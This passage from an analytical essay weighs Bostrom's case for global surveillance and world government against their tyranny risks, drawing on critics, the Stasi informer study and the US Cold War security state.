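Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. The paper does not estimate when the cost will fall that far.

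How reliable a surveillance system must be depends on how destructive the weapon is. Suppose 8,000 people each make one attempt to use it. If each success destroys a city and the system stops 99% of attempts, 80 cities are still destroyed, which civilization might survive. If a single success kills everyone, a 99% chance of stopping every attempt requires a system that misses no more than about one in 800,000, and no police force has come close to that rate.

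Bostrom presents all this as a reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves that probability open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also explicitly declines to judge whether the reasons in favour outweigh the reasons against. Among the reasons against, he lists these:

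- Despotic governments could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion.
- An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people with unusual beliefs could no longer hide in anonymity.
- People who knew that everything was on the record might become bland and guarded.
- A harmful ideology could capture a world government that ran the system and, as Caplan also feared, no rival would remain.

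The most difficult choice is when to build the Panopticon. A reliable one would take years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. Governments would therefore have to build the system before they knew whether they needed it. They could leave it switched off, but Bostrom acknowledges that "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on.

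### How many people want mass destruction

The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. Bostrom supports it by pointing to the diversity of human character and to two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, that sought nuclear and biological weapons. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe also needs enough skill and patience to carry it out, and people who want to destroy the world may have less of both than most people.

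The guess matters more for some technologies than for others. With easy nukes, devastation would take hundreds of competent attackers, so if the guess is a hundred times too high, the result could be a series of local disasters instead. With a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one attacker would be enough, and even if only one person in a billion were willing and able to release it, there would be about eight such people alive. The case for universal monitoring is therefore strongest for weapons that spread by themselves.

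The size of the residual may also depend on how governments behave. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule helps to create it. Ye Wenjie is a young astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, totalitarianism makes more people want to destroy civilization, and the growing threat then seems to require more surveillance.

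A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković offers no estimate. But the mechanism would matter if it were real, because the Panopticon can miss almost no attempts. If repression increased the number of attackers from 8,000 to 80,000, a system that missed one attempt in 800,000 would have about a 90% chance of stopping them all, down from 99%.

### Whether narrower defences would do

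Better vaccines and protective equipment might defeat an engineered virus without surveillance. A defender of Bostrom can reply that such a virus would not be a black ball, since a black ball devastates civilization by default. This reply preserves the argument that surveillance is necessary, but only for technologies that no other defence can stop, and whether any exist is the question in dispute.

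The need for surveillance can also change over time. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fireproof materials, and a germ is less dangerous to people whose immune systems can fight it. Bostrom similarly describes vulnerabilities as opening when someone discovers a weapon and closing when an affordable defence appears. If the defence appears ten years after the weapon, the world needs ten years of monitoring. It needs permanent monitoring only if no defence is possible, which he thinks may be true of nuclear explosions.

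Monitoring could also cover fewer people, because new techniques are often hard to use at first. If only 10,000 specialists could make a new pathogen, the one-in-a-million figure implies about a 1% chance that any of them would want to release it. Vetting those specialists and watching their laboratories would remove much of that risk without monitoring anyone else. Bostrom recommends starting with measures of this kind, such as having a few closely supervised companies make DNA to order so that customers do not own synthesis machines. He warns that such measures protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

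Bans may work better than the urn metaphor suggests. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field of existential risk studies, give the example of weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but research into such weapons seems to have declined after a 1976 convention prohibited them. The convention shows that states can give up a weapon that only states are likely to build. It is weaker evidence that a ban could prevent a discovery that thousands of people could make independently, although banning the research leading up to it might keep anyone from getting that far. Cremer and Kemp also object that stagnation is a catastrophe only for people who think humanity must reach the highest possible level of technology, and ask why humanity could not develop defences against asteroids without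 developing everything else.

Ćirković proposes looking into the urn before drawing from it. Researchers would map the possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and steer away from the dangerous branches. He argues that a rough map would be enough, just as a good mechanic can repair a car by knowing roughly how the parts work together, without knowing every part. But the map might itself be dangerous, because knowing that a black ball exists, and roughly where, may be most of what people need to find it. Nielsen recounts that the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told a writer there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but withheld the details. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design.

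### Whether the watchers become the larger danger

Cremer and Kemp doubt that the Panopticon would be aimed at the right people. They argue that the main creators of catastrophic hazards are powerful states, military industries and large technology firms, which also control most surveillance. Making students wear tags would not stop a government's weapons laboratory. They add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. That evidence concerns systems far weaker than the Panopticon, so it does not prove that the Panopticon would fail, but it does mean that the case for its success rests on a thought experiment.

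Restricting a weapon to a few officials would make it less likely that someone uses it to end the world, since a small group is unlikely to include anyone who wants to. But ordinary ambition is enough to lead someone to abuse a surveillance system, and it is much more common than a wish to end the world. Rulers with such a system would also have reason to develop new weapons to stay ahead of any rebels, while preventing everyone else from working on defences.

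The threshold for devastation is low enough that a technology could cross it without causing extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will invent an easy weapon of mass destruction, and that it would cause extinction in a fifth of those cases, making the extinction risk 2%. By the earlier rule for one-off risks, a perfect surveillance system is worth having for the sake of the long-term future only if its chance of becoming a permanent and worthless tyranny is below 2%. The other 8% consists of disasters from which civilization might recover. These would be terrible for the people who lived through them and could justify a good deal of temporary monitoring, but they are a poor reason to risk a permanent loss. The limit would be higher than 2% if new black balls kept appearing every century.

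Bostrom replies that someone may build a careless system even if others refuse to build a careful one. Suppose a crisis has a 30% chance of producing a rushed system, and such a system has a 50% chance of becoming a tyranny. The risk of tyranny is then 15%, so a careful system that prevented the rushed one and had a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny itself would lower the risk. But if the chance of a rushed system is only 10%, the risk without the careful system is 5%, and building it doubles that to 10%.

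Governments tend to rush to seize emergency powers, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and whose provisions still underpin much of the country's surveillance. They propose submitting any such measure to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who they think are more cautious than their governments about catastrophic risks. This might work well in calm times, but Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A citizens' assembly might then vote for such a policy, which would imprison 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

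### What informers did to East Germany

Surveillance can harm a society even if nobody uses it to seize power. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, recruited many informers, more in some areas than in others. A simple comparison of these areas could misstate the harm, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already troubled.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) combines two methods to separate the effects of spying from those of local conditions. A border discontinuity design compares places on either side of an administrative border, which tend to be alike in most respects but may have had different numbers of spies. An instrumental variable strategy uses only the differences in spying that arose from administrative features of the Stasi system, not those that might reflect local conditions.

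Lichter and colleagues found that, after Germany reunified, places where there had been more spies had persistently less trust, both between people and in institutions. These places also had lower incomes, more exposure to unemployment and less self-employment. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), used the number of informers in each county during the 1980s. It also reported less social activity, and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

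This is good evidence that the damage from surveillance can outlast the surveillance. A government that switched off its Panopticon after ten years should not expect society to recover at once. But decades of damage are brief compared with the futures at stake in decisions about extinction, and the study cannot show whether the damage would last for centuries.

It also compares more spying with less within a single dictatorship, so it does not show what surveillance would do in a democracy. The Stasi relied on people who informed on others they knew. Learning that a friend was a spy may destroy trust in a way that a camera does not, and Bostrom suggests that universal monitoring could even increase trust by making crime rare. On the other hand, East Germans could eventually move away, and their surveillance ended when their state did. Under a worldwide system, nobody could leave, and economists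 would have no less-watched region to use as a comparison.

### Monitoring that gives less control

The harm surveillance does depends on more than how much information the watcher has. Nielsen observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical citizen, and he is surprised that surveillance by technology companies and the US National Security Agency has not harmed individuals more. This may be partly because Apple, unlike the Stasi, cannot arrest people. A surveillance system meant to stop attackers would need the power to arrest them, or close ties to someone who had it.

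Nielsen proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. "Provable" means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He notes that most existing systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among organizations with different motives and often face no competition. He finds this encouraging because it leaves many obvious improvements to try. The proposal is a research aim and does not yet include a design. Competition may also be hard to achieve, since Nielsen himself describes surveillance as a natural monopoly.

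Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information that a particular decision requires. Suppose five bodies must consent to every search, and a would-be tyrant has a 20% chance of capturing each one. If the chances are independent, the tyrant captures all five about once in 3,000 tries. But the chances would be far from independent if a coup seized the whole government. Requiring five consents would also block some urgent searches, about 5% if each body has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing or failing to respond.

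Ordinary citizens could take over some of the officers' work. In a variant that Bostrom sketches in a note, the system removes identifying details from a suspicious recording and sends it to 100 people chosen at random, and the police receive the original only if at least ten of them vote for an investigation. Such a panel would be hard to bribe or intimidate, but its members would have to recognize what they were seeing. The recording would almost always reach the police if each member had a one in five chance of noticing something wrong, but only about 3% of the time if that chance were one in twenty, as it might be for an unfamiliar laboratory procedure.

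Cryptography can narrow a search further. Suppose 10,000 phones were near each of three robberies, and detectives want to know which phones were near all three. Normally they would obtain up to 30,000 numbers, almost all belonging to innocent people. With a technique called private set intersection, computers can compare encrypted versions of the lists and reveal only the numbers that appear on all three. A company that makes DNA could use a similar method to check each order against an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, and would learn nothing about the list unless there was a match.

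This kind of monitoring works only if someone knows in advance what to look for, if the prohibited act leaves a recognizable trace, and if attackers have no way around the checkpoint, such as a synthesis machine of their own. Someone must also verify that the list contains only what it should. Encryption hides the list from the public as well as from terrorists, so a government could secretly add new targets.

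The risk that a government will misuse surveillance depends largely on what the sensors can detect. Checks on DNA orders would not help it find its critics, but a camera around everyone's neck could help it find almost anyone. The narrower system, however, protects against only one kind of weapon. If people could make a nuclear weapon from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, checking DNA orders would not stop them.

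## Survival through world government

Surveillance cannot protect the world from the states that run it. The most thorough proposal for restraining them is a world government, which could take at least three forms:

- A unitary world state would control all military force. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, adopts four criteria for one from the political scientist Alexander Wendt: a monopoly of force, acceptance of that force as legitimate, the ability to make and enforce law everywhere, and the ability to act as a single agent.
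- A federation with divided powers would make binding rules about weapons, but several separate bodies would have to agree before anyone could use them.
- A system of governance would settle disputes and set common rules while countries kept their own armies, much as the European Union does for its members.

Bodies of the last kind have to rely on incentives. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build bombs. The boundaries between the forms are blurred. Assadi is unsure, for instance, whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, before its present constitution took effect.

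### What a central authority could prevent

Jebari and Adler argue that any of these forms of world government would reduce extinction risk, and in much the same ways. Each would make war between great powers less likely. They think only such a war could involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten extinction, since a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would probably not cause a severe enough nuclear winter.

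A world government would also end peacetime arms races. Frightened states build dangerous things quickly and carelessly. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler expect the same haste in a race to build AI.

Finally, a central authority could solve collective action problems, in which every country would gain if all contributed, but each prefers to leave the work to others. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, countries hoarded protective equipment and withheld data. A world authority could penalize countries that refused to cooperate and compensate those that contributed more than their share. It might also free some of the $2.4 trillion the world spent on its armed forces in 2023, though Jebari and Adler admit that governments might not spend the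 savings on safety.

They do not estimate how much the risk would fall. A world state could still have a civil war, with each side seizing part of the arsenal. Ending rivalry between states also would not stop a lone attacker with a virus, so the government would still need vaccines or surveillance.

People who have thought about nuclear weapons disagree about whether the looser forms of world government would prevent extinction at all. If all three forms were equally good at preventing it, the world could simply choose the one least likely to become a tyranny.

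### The nuclear one-worlders and the struggle for recognition

Nuclear one-worldism is the view that security in the nuclear age requires a revolutionary change in world political order. According to *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024), this view dominated debate about the bomb from about 1945 to 1960, when many people expected a nuclear war soon unless the world reorganized itself. The political theorist James Burnham wrote in 1947 that the bomb would either destroy civilization or lead to a world empire that alone controlled nuclear weapons.

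The one-worlders reasoned that a small state with nuclear weapons can destroy a large one, so no state can protect its people through its own strength. They concluded that submitting to a common power made more sense than it had when armies could hold a border. During the Cold War, most strategists came to rely on deterrence instead, and the one-worlders lost influence. Their position revived in the mid-1980s, as scientists learned more about what nuclear war would do to the biosphere and people began to fear that terrorists might obtain nuclear weapons.

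Craig defends the strict version of this view, that only a world state could prevent nuclear war. A world government that let countries keep nuclear weapons could not force them to obey, and a conflict with one of them could lead to the war it was meant to prevent.

Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable, probably within about 200 years, partly because of weapons. As Jebari and Adler explain his argument, people and nations also want others to recognize them as equals with rights of their own, and will sometimes risk their safety for it. One-sided recognition does not last, because those denied it keep fighting for it and respect from people you consider inferior is not worth much. As states come to recognize each other, their wars become more limited, and they then band together against the few that still attack. But any state can still leave such an arrangement, so states can withdraw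 recognition from each other unless a world state makes it a right.

If Wendt is correct, a worldwide tyranny would be unstable because its subjects would always struggle against it. But this depends on suppression being difficult, which it might not be for a ruler with robot police or subjects designed to be loyal. Humanity might also go extinct before reaching the outcome Wendt describes. If the risk of extinction were one in six per century, the chance of surviving the 200 years would be about 69%.

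The political scientist John Mearsheimer doubts that a world government will emerge. He argues that states use international institutions to serve their own interests, and that oceans make it too hard for any one country to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites and cyber warfare have made distance less of an obstacle. This weakens the objection to conquest but makes the prospect of it more alarming. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%.

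How a world government came about would affect how much good it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports that Rousseau thought the evils committed in creating one might outweigh its benefits. War could be one such evil. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that Bertrand Russell, though he opposed nuclear weapons, once argued for war against the Soviet Union as the only way to achieve the global government that those weapons had made necessary.

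### A soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant warned in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose their force as a government's range expands. The result would be "a soulless despotism" that would destroy "the seed of good" and finally decay into anarchy. Pauline Kleingeld (*Approaching Perpetual Peace*, 2004) thinks Kant objected only to a world state created by violence. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* replies that violent origins do not by themselves make a state despotic, since Kant accepted that ordinary civil society usually began with violence too.

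Caplan feared that a totalitarian world government would last, whereas Kant expected such a despotism to collapse. If Kant is right, both the tyranny and the protection would be temporary, and the government's weapons would go to whoever seized them first.

A world state would also remove the option of leaving. The investor Peter Thiel told the Hoover Institution in 2024 that it would be "like East Germany with no escape", and predicted high taxes because nobody could move away. High taxes are a minor worry compared with extinction, but people fleeing persecution would also have nowhere to go. Leaving can also become harder without a world government. In lectures described in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel complained that tax treaties and financial surveillance already make it impossible for Americans to escape taxation by their own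 government.

With only one government, nobody could try a different policy and show that it worked better. Assadi cites Robin Hanson's concern that firms, legal systems and software tend to "rot" as they age. Competitors normally replace the ones that decay, but a world government would have no competitors.

A world government is also a single point of failure. Suppose ten countries of equal population each have a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny this century, and a world government would have the same chance. In both cases, a tenth of humanity ends up under tyranny on average. But the chance that no free country remains is 10% with one government and one in ten billion with ten countries, if their fates are independent. Real countries influence each other, as those in the Soviet bloc did, so the true gap is smaller. The difference still matters for the long-term future if Caplan is right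 that free neighbours help bring down totalitarian regimes.

### Dividing authority over weapons

Deudney accepts that nuclear weapons have made the present system of states unsafe, but rejects a world state as the remedy. Governments kill their own citizens as well as fighting each other, and nobody could rescue the subjects of a world state that turned on them. He proposes restraining the weapons instead. States would dismantle many of them, keep the remaining parts separate, and slow the steps needed to use them. Launching a weapon would require several independent authorities to agree.

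Deudney argues that this is possible because a world government would have no foreign enemies. Existing countries concentrate power largely to defend themselves against other countries. Without that need, the founders of a world government could leave out the armed forces that a tyrant would need.

Craig objects that such a federation could not make a nuclear power obey. He also argues that Russia and China would see it as American rule, since it borrows its checks and balances from the liberal tradition. They would refuse to join, as the Soviet Union refused the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. The record of arms control since then gives his argument some support. Deudney's own history describes decades of successful treaties that began to break down around the turn of the century, partly because the United States withdrew from several.

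But illiberal powers would be at least as reluctant to hand all their weapons to a world state, and Craig acknowledges that they would not accept one dominated by a rival. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and a tyranny would be permanent and worth nothing.

| Arrangement | Remaining risk of extinction | Chance of tyranny | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
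| No world government | 20% | None | 80% |
| World state | 5% | 15% | 80.75% |
| Federation | 10% | 3% | 87.3% |

On these figures, trying for the federation is better than having the world state unless there is about a 90% chance that the great powers will reject the federation, which would leave the risk at 20%. This comparison overstates the case for the world state because it assumes that the great powers would accept one.

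Deudney's proposal largely answers both fears for nuclear weapons. They are hard to make, and only states have them, so inspectors can count them and several authorities can share control. The proposal works less well for engineered viruses. A federation that had to stop individuals from making a virus would need police and surveillance, and a would-be tyrant could use both without an army. Also, if one country secretly rebuilt its nuclear arsenal, the others would need enough force to disarm it, and anyone who took control of that force could threaten everyone else. Spreading the force among many countries would make a takeover harder, but it would also let any of them refuse to act.

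### What competition might choose

Keeping power divided also risks what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming themselves or die. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had decided that humanity should.

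Something similar could happen to future minds. If people could copy and modify digital workers, employers might favour those that cared only about their jobs. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, such minds might stop being conscious because consciousness did not help them compete, and civilization would survive with perhaps nobody left to enjoy it.

Assadi names three things that could prevent this:

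- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants.
- Strong coordination could achieve the same without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, avoided overfishing by drawing lots for fishing spots and moving one spot along each day, and they enforced the system themselves.
- A strong advantage for defence would let a community live as it liked without being conquered. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands enjoyed this until farmers had ships that could reach them.

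If an evolutionary future is inevitable when world government, strong coordination and a defensive advantage are all missing, it is at least as likely as that combination. For example, if there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination without one, and a 50% chance of no defensive advantage without either, the chance that all three are missing is 21%. This doesn't account for the possibility that humanity dies out first.

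These figures also suggest how much risk of tyranny would be acceptable in a world government. Without a world government, the chance of an evolutionary future is 30%. If such a future would be worth half as much as the alternative, the expected loss is 15% of the alternative's value. On these grounds alone, a world government that reliably prevented an evolutionary future would be worth having if its chance of becoming a permanent and worthless tyranny was below 15%.

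The weak point is the assumption that an evolutionary future would lose half the value. Assadi leaves open how good or bad it would be, and notes that competition also helped produce much of what is good about the present world. A world government would also have to last, because one that broke up after a million years would leave most of the Earth's habitable future to competition. Assadi warns that promoting world government could lead to global tyranny and suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising.

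### Fear as a route to power

Thiel argues that fear of extinction could bring about a world tyranny. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* quotes a 2023 talk at Oxford in which he suggested that "perhaps we should fear the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon". He told the Hoover Institution that two early twentieth-century novelists, Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, had imagined the Antichrist ruling the world but could not explain how he persuaded people to submit. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supply the explanation, because the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and offer the biblical "peace and safety". Thiel sees an early version of this offer in *One World or None*, a 1946 film about the atomic bomb.

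Thiel developed the idea in lectures in San Francisco in 2025 and in later talks in Paris and Rome. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe in First Things, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI, but it also links the Antichrist to promises of peace. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Thiel accused both men of this in Nashville that September and October. Thiel presents AI regulation as a path towards centralized control.

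Critics find the theory convenient for Thiel. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses, and that treating regulators as agents of the Antichrist makes it impossible to debate any regulation on its merits. The New Republic adds that Palantir itself helps governments with surveillance. Neither criticism shows that Thiel is wrong about fear. But the historian Robert Fuller told the magazine that talk of the Antichrist also creates a crisis mentality, which people can use to justify immoral acts. Thiel's warning could therefore have the same effect he attributes to warnings about extinction.

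Thiel argues that people who fear a catastrophe will accept a world government they would otherwise reject. History can test this claim, though no evidence could settle the theological question of whether an Antichrist is coming. The years after 1945 are the best test so far, and they count against the strong form of the claim. Fear of the bomb was intense, prominent thinkers called for a world state, and only one country had nuclear weapons. Even so, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up its atomic programme, because each feared the other would cheat. Fear has often helped national governments gain power over their own citizens, but a world government requires them to give up power, and fear of rivals makes them less willing to do so.

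This is only one case, and a worse scare might end differently. The outcome would also depend on what people agreed to. A law requiring AI companies to accept outside audits leaves every country independent, and voters can repeal it. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that stopping dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere", but that is true only if people can build such AI on ordinary computers. If building it requires huge data centres, inspectors could watch those instead.

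Thiel also says that nobody worries about a one-world state. That may be true of the general public, but people who study extinction risk do worry about it. Caplan, Bostrom and Ord have all written about permanent tyranny. Thiel says he asks people to choose between "Antichrist or Armageddon" because both sound terrible, so people will look for a third way. Deudney's federation is an attempt to find one.

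## The Cold War security state as a test case

After 1945, fear of nuclear war changed the governments that had the bomb, though it did not produce a world government. The Cold War is the only period in which states reorganized themselves for decades around a danger that could end civilization, so it can help test whether such a danger leads to tyranny. One scholar had made a prediction about this before anyone built an atomic bomb.

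### The garrison state

The political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941), in *The Garrison State*, considered whether the world was moving towards states in which "specialists on violence" would be the most powerful group. His main reason was air power. Bombers put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, so a country preparing for war would have to manage everyone's work and morale. He expected such a state to have these features:

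- Military officers would hold the highest posts and choose their own successors.
- Plebiscites would replace elections, rival parties would disappear, and any assembly would meet briefly to approve its leaders' decisions.
- Everyone would have a duty to work, and unskilled workers and suspected opponents would do forced labour.
- No economic, religious or cultural organization would exist outside the government, except for secret societies.
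- Rulers would hold back the production of consumer goods and use war scares to keep people willing to go without.

Lasswell called the garrison state "no dogmatic forecast" and gave no date for it, so its absence in any one year would not prove him wrong. By his standard, a garrison state had to be fairly permanent and accepted by its people, so military powers granted during an emergency did not qualify. The Cold War lasted more than forty years, long enough for one to develop.

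### What the United States built

The National Security Act of 1947 put the armed forces under a secretary of defense and created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had already imposed strict secrecy on nuclear research. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (van Buuren, 2025) explains that the government treated information about building nuclear weapons as "born secret", even if it came from unclassified sources, so nobody could be sure what the rule covered. The president alone could decide to use the bomb.

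In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, although he feared a "witch hunt". According to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*, the government screened more than five million workers from 1947 to 1956. An estimated 2,700 were dismissed and another 12,000 resigned, or about one dismissal for every 1,850 people screened and one departure for every 340. According to *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*, the rules became harsher in 1951, when a "reasonable doubt" about someone's loyalty became enough for dismissal, which in effect made employees prove their innocence. These totals may leave out many victims. OutHistory's *U.S. President Truman Creates Loyalty-Security Program* reports that thousands of gay, lesbian and bisexual employees lost federal jobs as supposed security risks in the 1950s and 1960s.

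Domestic spying affected far more people, and most of them never knew. A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated it in the mid-1970s. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reported that FBI headquarters had opened over 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The CIA had photographed the contents of nearly 250,000 letters, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained millions of private telegrams. At one point, the FBI also had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

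Some programmes went beyond watching people. Under COINTELPRO, FBI agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. The FBI also tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. as a leader, partly because it thought he might one day abandon non-violence.

Military spending fell from about 37% of national output in 1945 to less than 4% in 1948, then rose to about 14% in 1953, during the Korean War. It was roughly 7–9% in the 1960s and about 3% by the end of the 1990s, still above its 1940 level of less than 2%.

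### A smaller state than Lasswell expected

By Lasswell's standard, the United States did not become a garrison state. Parties still competed in elections, Congress still controlled the budget, and people bought more consumer goods than ever. Aaron Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, argues that American distrust of central power prevented a garrison state. According to a summary in the Claremont Review of Books, he thinks that without this distrust the country might have had higher taxes, central planning of industry and government production of weapons. Truman ran into this distrust several times. Congress never put into effect the universal military training he wanted, and the Supreme Court ruled against him when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

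Friedberg also thinks that this restraint helped the United States win. As Domin (2002) explains in a review, the country could outlast the Soviet Union because it had not stifled its own economy and technology. If so, keeping its society freer also made the country safer. But the Claremont Review points out that more pressure on Moscow in the 1940s and 1950s might have ended the Cold War sooner, and that limits on defence spending would have looked foolish if war had broken out.

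Distrust of government may not be the whole explanation. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* recalls an older argument that alliances kept the state small, because a United States without allies would have to stay permanently mobilized.

The bomb may also have helped. Lasswell assumed that a major war would need everyone's labour, but a few people can launch nuclear missiles. Van Buuren describes the argument that nuclear weapons spared democracies a series of conventional wars that might have made them militaristic. The bomb could therefore have reduced the army's hold on society while giving the president much more power.

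Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* takes a darker view of the same period. Hogan accepts that things could have been much worse, but the Claremont Review quotes him on the costs, including military influence in civilian affairs, less money for housing and education, and "an increasingly imperial presidency". Much of his disagreement with Friedberg is about what to compare the Cold War state with, since it was much freer than a garrison state but also much more powerful than the American government of 1940.

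### Whether a democracy can control the bomb

The historian Garry Wills thinks the bomb did lasting damage to the Constitution. In a talk on his book, *Bomb Power* (2010), he says that earlier American wars suspended parts of the Constitution but that most of these emergencies ended when the wars did. After 1945, a new emergency began at once. The Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb without Congress knowing what it was paying for, became a model because it had worked. Once a president could start a nuclear war alone, asking permission for a smaller war seemed unnecessary. Wills says Secretary of State Dean Acheson advised Truman not to ask Congress to approve the Korean War, although it would have agreed, because asking would weaken the president's authority to act instantly.

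Coffey, in a review of *Bomb Power*, objects that Wills explains everything by a single cause, and quotes Alexander Hamilton's remark that war naturally strengthens the executive. The dates support this objection. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* (1976) traces the FBI's domestic intelligence work to a 1936 executive branch decision, and the loyalty programme originated in a 1939 law. These practices predate the bomb, though it gave presidents a strong reason to continue them.

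Presidential control of nuclear weapons, however, clearly began with the bomb. Elaine Scarry (2014), in *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, calls these weapons "out of ratio" because they let a very small group do enormous damage. Soldiers and factory workers can hinder a conventional war by refusing to take part, but a nuclear war needs too few people for this to work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* criticizes Scarry for giving little credit to the scientists and officials who have worked for arms control since 1946. Their work may have made nuclear war less likely, but it did not give the public a say in whether to start one.

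In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), the political theorist Robert Dahl wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably mattered to more people than any old-fashioned dictator's had. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture published in Spanish, he argues against guardianship, his term for trusting experts with such decisions.

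Experts know more than voters about missiles, but the hardest questions are moral, such as when a country should surrender rather than keep fighting. Dahl imagines a choice that technical knowledge cannot settle. Under one strategy, war is unlikely but would kill almost everyone in the United States. Under the other, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of the population. If the chances of war were 2% and 6%, the second strategy would make war three times as likely but have fewer expected deaths, 1.5% of the population instead of 2%.

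The experts' practical record is not reassuring either. American planners put several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union did the same, as critics had expected. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. Dahl also quotes the official in charge of the "football", the briefcase a president needs to order a nuclear attack. The official wrote that presidents could not open it themselves, because only the military aides and the head of the White House military office had the combination.

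Dahl's deeper objection is that citizens can take power back from guardians only by revolution. Citizens can vote a president out, but that would not help once a nuclear war had begun.

Van Buuren distinguishes the limits that nuclear weapons themselves place on democracy from those that result from strategy. Missiles arrive within minutes, which is the usual reason for giving one person control, but a country needs to act that fast only if it wants to retaliate before an attack destroys its weapons or kills its leaders. In 1985 the United States estimated that after a Soviet attack on Europe it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. That would be enough time to consult some members of Congress. Submarines could retaliate weeks after an attack, and India has chosen a strategy of delayed retaliation. George Perkovich, in a *Book Review* (2010) of *Bomb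 Power*, also argues that the end of the Cold War should allow more deliberation without giving up deterrence.

Other limits are harder to remove. If deterrence depends on a bluff, voters cannot openly decide to bluff without weakening the threat. A nuclear war could also destroy the courts and elections that would hold a president to account, and kill people in countries that had no say in it. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, but that governments could control them much more democratically. Presidents may therefore have gained more power from the nuclear danger than it required.

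### What changed back

The domestic programmes were easier to undo. The FBI ended COINTELPRO in 1971, after activists stole documents from one of its offices and sent them to newspapers. Later in the decade, Congress created permanent intelligence committees and required a special court to approve most domestic wiretaps for foreign intelligence. In 1978 another law ended the powers that came with the emergency Truman had declared in 1950, so Wills is wrong to suggest that nothing lapsed.

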